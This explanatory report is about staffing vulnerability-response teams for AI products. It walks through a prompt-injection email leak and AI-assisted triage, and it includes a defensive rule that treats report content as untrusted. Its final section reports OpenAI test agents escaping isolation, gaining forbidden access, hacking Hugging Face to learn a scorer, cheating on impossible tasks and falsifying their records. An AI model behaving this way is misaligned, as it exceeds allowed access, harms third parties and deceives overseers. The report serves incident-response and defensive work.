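The application security engineer rates the leak high when automatic sending is on. The company's rules require switching off the exposed function the same day a leak is rated high. The product representative objects that customers pay for automatic replies. He proposes keeping them for people the customer has written to before, while emails from strangers would produce only drafts for review. He argues that this would justify a medium rating because an attacker would need an existing relationship with the victim.

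The engineer tests his proposal that afternoon. From an outside account, she asks an ordinary question about opening hours, and a colleague playing the customer answers it by hand, which makes her account a known correspondent. She then starts the attack, and a planted string comes back after the ninth email. An attacker could get past the proposed rule with one polite question and a short wait, so the rating stays high. The case lead switches off automatic sending for all 6,000 mailboxes that evening. The product representative could still ask a senior manager to accept the risk, but after seeing the test he doesn't. He is told that the search limit has to pass its tests before the function can come back.

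The next day, the company sends customers an early warning that leaves out the wording of the attack.

The model engineer meanwhile replays the saved inputs 300 times and gets 41 leaks. He then deletes a line in the system prompt that tells the assistant to draw on related messages, and gets 19 leaks in 300 replays. When he restores the line, he gets 43. If the line made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 41 and 19 would occur only about 0.3% of the time. The line therefore contributes to the leak, but deleting it wouldn't be enough, because an attacker who sent ten emails would still succeed about half the time.

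He records the line as a contributing cause and the model's tendency to follow instructions in emails as a known condition that remains. The company rents the model, so he can't examine the weights. The legal representative therefore sends the findings to the supplier and asks CERT/CC to check whether other vendors have the same problem.

The search limit is ready on 20 October. The application security engineer runs 500 searches without the model, and none returns a message that the addressee hadn't sent or received. The specialist repeats the original attack 50 times, then tries reworded versions, and finds no disclosures. For the recruitment firm, the product representative proposes a setting that lets recruiters pick interviewers' emails by hand, and the engineer confirms that an incoming email can't make the selection for them. The company turns automatic sending back on. The support-desk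 product gets the same search limit on 27 October.

In the first draft of the advisory, the communications staff claim that the fix is complete and that no customers were affected. The model engineer refuses to confirm that the fix is complete, and the application security engineer refuses to confirm that no customers were affected, because neither has the evidence to do so.

The legal representative publishes a corrected advisory on 3 November, almost four weeks before the researcher's talk. It credits her and gives the repair date for each product. It also states that the company found no leaked messages in its logs since 12 September, and that the model may still follow instructions hidden in an email but can no longer search messages the addressee never sent or received. The advisory omits the exact wording of the attack while CERT/CC waits to hear back from other vendors. In the internal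 record, the case lead adds a requirement to repeat the attack before anyone widens the model's search again.

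## How many people does a team need, and how should it be organised?

At least six people worked on the email-assistant report at various points over five weeks, none of them full time. A company planning a team has to estimate how many hours of work it will get each week and decide whom it must be able to reach when a case needs them. A small vendor may have ten hours of work a week and still need six people it can call on.

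### Estimating the workload

Suppose a company receives 40 vulnerability reports a week, and an analyst needs 45 minutes for a first assessment of each. Ten reports then need three hours of exploit validation, and two need 20 hours of model engineering. These numbers are invented, and a company should replace them with figures from its own records.

| Work | Cases a week | Hours per case | Total hours | People at 30 hours a week |
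|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment | 40 | 0.75 | 30 | 1.0 |
| Exploit validation | 10 | 3 | 30 | 1.0 |
| Model engineering | 2 | 20 | 40 | 1.3 |
| Total | | | 100 | 3.3 |

Counting 30 working hours per person leaves time for meetings, training and maintaining the test systems. For $R$ reports, $V$ exploit validations and $M$ model-engineering cases, the team needs

$$\frac{0.75R + 3V + 20M}{30}$$

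people. If the two hard cases become four, the total rises to 140 hours, or 4.7 people. Those two extra cases take as much time as 53 extra first assessments. All the extra work also falls on the model engineers, so the company would need 2.7 of them instead of 1.3, and hiring another analyst wouldn't help.

The number of hard cases will also vary from week to week. If they arrive independently and average two a week, about 32% of weeks will bring at least three and 14% at least four. Model engineers with exactly 40 hours a week for this work would build up a backlog, because they can't save unused hours from a quiet week for a busy one. Some root-cause work can wait if a control outside the model already prevents the harm, as the search limit did for the email assistant.

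The total also leaves out the product and legal representatives. If each spent an hour on every report that reached exploit validation, they would add 20 hours and bring the total to 4.0 people.

### How long triage takes at Elastic and Splunk

Two software companies have published estimates of triage time. One of them, Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, estimates that a typical report takes a senior security engineer 30 to 60 minutes, which often includes setting up a system to check the claim. At that rate, the first assessments in the example would take 20 to 40 hours, and the team would need 3.0 to 3.7 people.

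Splunk's estimate is much higher. In *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, Nitu says that going from a new report to a proposed verdict could take two or three hours, or five, six or more for a complex case. His figure probably includes much of the exploit validation, since the verdict comes with exact steps for reproducing the problem. With two to three hours in place of the first two rows of the table, the team would need 4.0 to 5.3 people.

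Neither company explains how it measured these times, and the reports they describe mostly concern conventional software. A weakness that depends on a model's behaviour can take longer to assess. The specialist in the email-assistant case had to do 50 attack runs and 50 control runs, then spend an afternoon reading the drafts. In forty-five minutes, a specialist can decide whether a report warrants that experiment but can't complete it.

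### What AI-assisted triage changes

Elastic received more than 1,390 reports through the bug bounty platform HackerOne in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. That is about 53 a week, compared with 12 to 16 in earlier years. If each report takes 45 minutes to assess initially, that work would have grown from about 9–12 hours a week to about 40. Elastic blames the increase on language models, which let people write reports with almost no effort.

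Nitu is more cautious, saying that rising numbers don't prove AI caused every increase. But he describes programmes that couldn't keep up with many poor or automated reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports. Superthread closed its programme, and Winston AI temporarily closed its public one.

Elastic's analysts spend most of their time on reports that they eventually close as informative or not applicable. Elastic now uses an AI agent for the first assessment, and the agent rejects about 70% of reports before anyone tries to reproduce them. About half of the reproduction attempts succeed, so at most about 15% of reports are reproduced automatically. HackerOne's own AI filters out some reports before Elastic's agent sees them, so the share among all submissions is probably lower.

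Elastic's agent, which runs on Claude, processes a report in eight stages. It assesses who could realistically carry out the attack and whether that person already has the same access legitimately. A second AI review assesses the report independently before comparing its result with the first. If the two results differ fundamentally, the case goes to an engineer. Otherwise, the system may try to reproduce the problem on a separate temporary machine. Processing a typical report costs about $2.

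In a test on 764 old reports, the agent agreed with the human decision 85% of the time. If people rejected most of those reports, a system that rejected everything would also agree with most decisions, so the 85% would be less impressive. On an earlier sample of 300 reports, after five rounds of adjustment, people had accepted only 68% of the reports that the agent accepted. Elastic doesn't say what share of real vulnerabilities the agent wrongly rejected, which matters more for security.

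Elastic argues that the agent's accuracy affects efficiency and not safety, because a person reviews every report before the company acts on it. This depends on how carefully the person reads. A reviewer with five minutes and a convincing explanation of why a report is wrong may just agree. In more than 30% of analyses, early versions of the agent also adopted the finder's wording without checking it, and Elastic says human analysts are prone to the same error. Splunk's system rejects a report only if there is positive proof that it is a duplicate or a false alarm, and otherwise leaves the case open for a person.

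Suppose an AI agent cuts the analyst's part of a first assessment from 45 minutes to ten. The example workload falls from 100 hours to 77, which takes 2.6 people. The saving is larger if the company gets 80 reports a week and the extra 40 are all worthless. The team would then need 4.3 people without the agent and 2.8 with it. Model engineering still takes 40 hours either way, so faster triage does little for a team that is short of model engineering time.

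AI vulnerabilities are also harder to triage this way. Elastic adjusted its rules using more than 3,300 past reports, and even then a sample of 300 had hidden errors in particular categories, such as too much scepticism about one common kind of web attack. A company that has received 20 prompt-injection reports has very little data to calibrate its rules with. Automatic reproduction would have to run the model many times and check whether each leak is real, and neither company describes doing this.

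A good report of a prompt injection contains a working one, which could mislead the triage agent even if the finder is honest. Splunk tells its system to treat everything in a report as untrusted evidence and never as an instruction. A model may not always follow that rule, so Elastic's restrictions on what its agent can do are the stronger protection. The agent can't write to finders, open tickets for the product engineers or access the company's HackerOne password key.

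People still make those decisions at Elastic. At Splunk, the system can post a verdict to an internal ticket if the evidence is complete, but people write the rules, handle exceptions, decide on payments and talk to the finders. For an AI product, people would also have to decide whether a behaviour is expected and how much remaining risk to accept.

### Distributed, centralised and hybrid teams

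FIRST's *Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT) Services Framework* (2020) describes three common ways to organise the people who handle vulnerability reports.

| Model | Who does the work | Where it fits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed | A small core team receives reports, sets procedures and drafts advisories. Engineers in the product teams assess and repair the problems. | A large company with varied products | The engineers report to other managers |
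| Centralised | A larger PSIRT, with staff from several departments, assesses reports and supplies code fixes | A smaller company, or one whose products are similar | The specialist team is expensive and scales poorly as products multiply |
| Hybrid | The company combines features of both | Depends on its size, structure, products and development strategy | People may be unsure which group handles a case |

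FIRST lists no difficulty with the hybrid model, so the one given here is an inference. FIRST published its guidance in 2020, before products based on large language models became common. It offers the guidance as best practice and doesn't compare how well the three structures perform.

In the example workload, a distributed team would borrow its 40 hours of model engineering from people whose managers may want them to build features instead. The company should reserve those hours in advance, because if a case lead has to ask for them each time, product deadlines will often take priority. FIRST recommends that the PSIRT report to an executive who confirms its authority, so that the PSIRT can keep an independent view of the company's products.

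### Core, extended and specialist staff

Most reports don't need the whole team. OWASP suggests a core team that joins every incident, an extended team whose members depend on the type of incident, and specialists for particular situations. It doesn't say which roles belong in which tier, so each company has to decide.

For vulnerability reports about the email assistant, the core could be the case lead, the AI security specialist and the application security engineer, who can establish whether a report is real and whether the harm is possible. The model engineer would join when the model's behaviour matters, and the product and legal representatives when a confirmed weakness affects customers or when personal data is found. The specialist tier could include a forensic analyst or an outside investigator. A company shouldn't call in every role OWASP lists for every case, since the additional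 roles for robots and vehicles include an electrician and an emergency medical responder.

The main risk is calling people too late. In the email-assistant case, the team needed the legal representative on the first day, because the researcher's screenshot contained a private message and the researcher had a conference talk planned. The company can list triggers on its intake form, such as personal data, a publication date or signs of a real attack, and call the legal representative whenever one applies.

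OWASP also gives typical sizes for AI incident response teams:

| Company | Suggested team |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 employees | 5 to 7 people, most of them with other jobs |
| 200 to 2,000 employees | 8 to 15 people in a "virtual" team, with engineers taking weekly turns on call for model problems |
| More than 2,000 employees, or a regulated business | A permanent group with sub-teams and regional managers |

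These figures count the people listed, not full-time jobs. OWASP presents the structures as typical but gives no data on workloads or results.

### A frontier laboratory

A developer of the most capable models has many products but only a few models, so a hybrid team makes sense. Application security engineers can work within the product teams, where they know the permissions and tools. A central group of AI security specialists and model engineers can handle weaknesses in the shared models, because otherwise several product teams might investigate the same fault separately.

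The laboratory also has to cover nights and weekends. Staffing one role around the clock means filling 168 hours a week, which takes 5.6 people at 30 hours each, more than the example's entire workload requires. OWASP recommends regional managers who hand incidents over between time zones, but model engineers and lawyers can usually be on call instead of working shifts.

A PSIRT may not cover all of a laboratory's systems. FIRST distinguishes a PSIRT from an enterprise CSIRT, which protects the company's own computers and networks. A model that misbehaves during internal testing may damage those networks before it is part of a product. Both teams should therefore be able to call on the same specialists in model behaviour.

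### A company that rents its model

A company building on another firm's model can't inspect or retrain the weights, so it has less use for a full-time model engineer. It still needs someone to replay saved inputs, change the system prompt and compare model versions. If this work takes five hours for each hard case instead of 20, the example workload falls to 70 hours, or 2.3 people, but the company has to wait for the supplier to do the rest of the model work.

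FIRST says that employees, vendors, contractors or a mixture can fill the positions in a PSIRT. The AI security specialist is probably the easiest technical role to fill from outside, because knowledge of attacks is useful at many companies and a consultant can run tests on an isolated copy of the system. An outside law firm can supply legal advice. The application security engineer is harder to bring in from outside, since an outsider needs time to learn how the company's permissions and tools work. Only the company can supply a product representative who knows what it has promised its customers.

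After an incident, the root-cause analysis that OWASP tells customers to demand from their provider should come with a list of repairs and a timetable for future controls. For a vulnerability that nobody has exploited, the company should ask for similar information:

- the exact model version that answered the saved requests, and the dates of any changes
- the result of replaying those requests on that version, including the number of runs
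- whether the cause lies in the weights, the supplier's instructions or its serving software
- which other versions and access channels have the same weakness
- what the supplier changed, and how often the original and reworded attacks succeeded afterwards

The supplier may answer slowly or say it doesn't know the cause, so the company also needs its own logs and a fixed set of test inputs to run regularly. OWASP suggests checking doubtful outputs with another provider's model, which can catch a wrong answer but can't show why the first model gave it.

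### A small vendor

Suppose a vendor with 30 employees receives three reports a week. One needs exploit validation, and every fourth week there is a hard case that takes 20 hours. With the same times as before, the work would take about ten hours a week, or a third of one person's job, so hiring four specialists would make no sense.

One security engineer could act as case lead, AI security specialist and application security engineer. The developer who wrote the assistant could do the model engineering, the founder could represent the product side, and an outside lawyer could advise when needed. This is a centralised team in FIRST's terms, although nobody works on it full time. OWASP similarly describes small companies in which a security analyst also serves as the AI specialist and an engineer alternates between product work and incident duty.

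If one person reproduces the attack, validates it and tests the repair, others are unlikely to notice a mistake in the set-up. A second developer can repeat the control runs from the saved inputs without knowing much about security. The developer who wrote the repair shouldn't be the only person to test it, and the founder shouldn't lower a severity rating just before a launch. If the vendor has nobody to spare, it can pay a consultant for half a day to check its most serious cases.

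Holidays are a bigger problem than the average workload. OWASP recommends a list with a primary and a secondary contact for each role, and an outside monitoring service for nights and weekends. The secondary contact should at least know how to switch off a tool, save the logs and reach the lawyer, but doesn't have to finish the investigation.

### Outside investigators after the Hugging Face breach

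In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several groups with different expertise then investigated.

OpenAI reconstructed the events and examined why its safeguards had failed. It brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings and help identify improvements to OpenAI's technology and procedures. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, examined why the models had behaved as they did. In its summary, OpenAI describes their work as a separate, independent investigation of alignment, meaning whether the models acted in line with their assigned goals.

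Two METR employees and one Redwood employee spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents had communicated when they should have been isolated, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

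The investigators concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to their tests. Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible and had started looking for ways to cheat. A conventional security investigation can show which systems an intruder entered, but it might not uncover this motive. The motive affects what needs to be fixed, because better network controls would not correct the impossible tasks or the agents' tendency to cheat.

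METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated. An engineer who relied on those records alone could have misread what some agents did, so a team investigating such a case needs people who can check the records against other evidence.

The outside review was narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two organisations to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the official start as 26 June, but nearly all the records it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The remit excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure and the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

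METR accepted no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators affected some decisions about wording and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. A company that wants outsiders to judge its own conduct should give them a wider scope and make them less dependent on its approval.

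OpenAI's own account is the main source on the missed warnings. In May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious network activity to a test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service, and took the service offline. Testing resumed two days later.

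The leaders responsible for incident response had not recognised the significance of the agents' communication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI detected more suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

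Staff in different parts of OpenAI had seen parts of the problem before the breach. A specialist in model behaviour working with the responders might have recognised that a compromised server and a series of strange messages were part of the same incident. Nobody can know whether this would have prevented the attack, but the possibility is a reason to include such a specialist early. OpenAI's plan now includes a more centralised incident response process.

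The investigation also shows how much work outside experts can face. Reading 1,300 records at half an hour each would take one person almost 22 weeks at 30 hours a week, and these records were extremely long. METR had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Its staff had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but returned twice to ask how the company had compiled the data and to get a more complete set. A company that may need outside investigators should practise exporting its logs before an emergency.

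Six days was too short for a full root-cause analysis. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a deeper investigation, METR also recommends experiments that remove parts of the training data. Shorter initial investigations could give the public the basic facts sooner. A company that rents its model from a supplier can't provide most of this access, so outside investigators would also need the supplier's cooperation.
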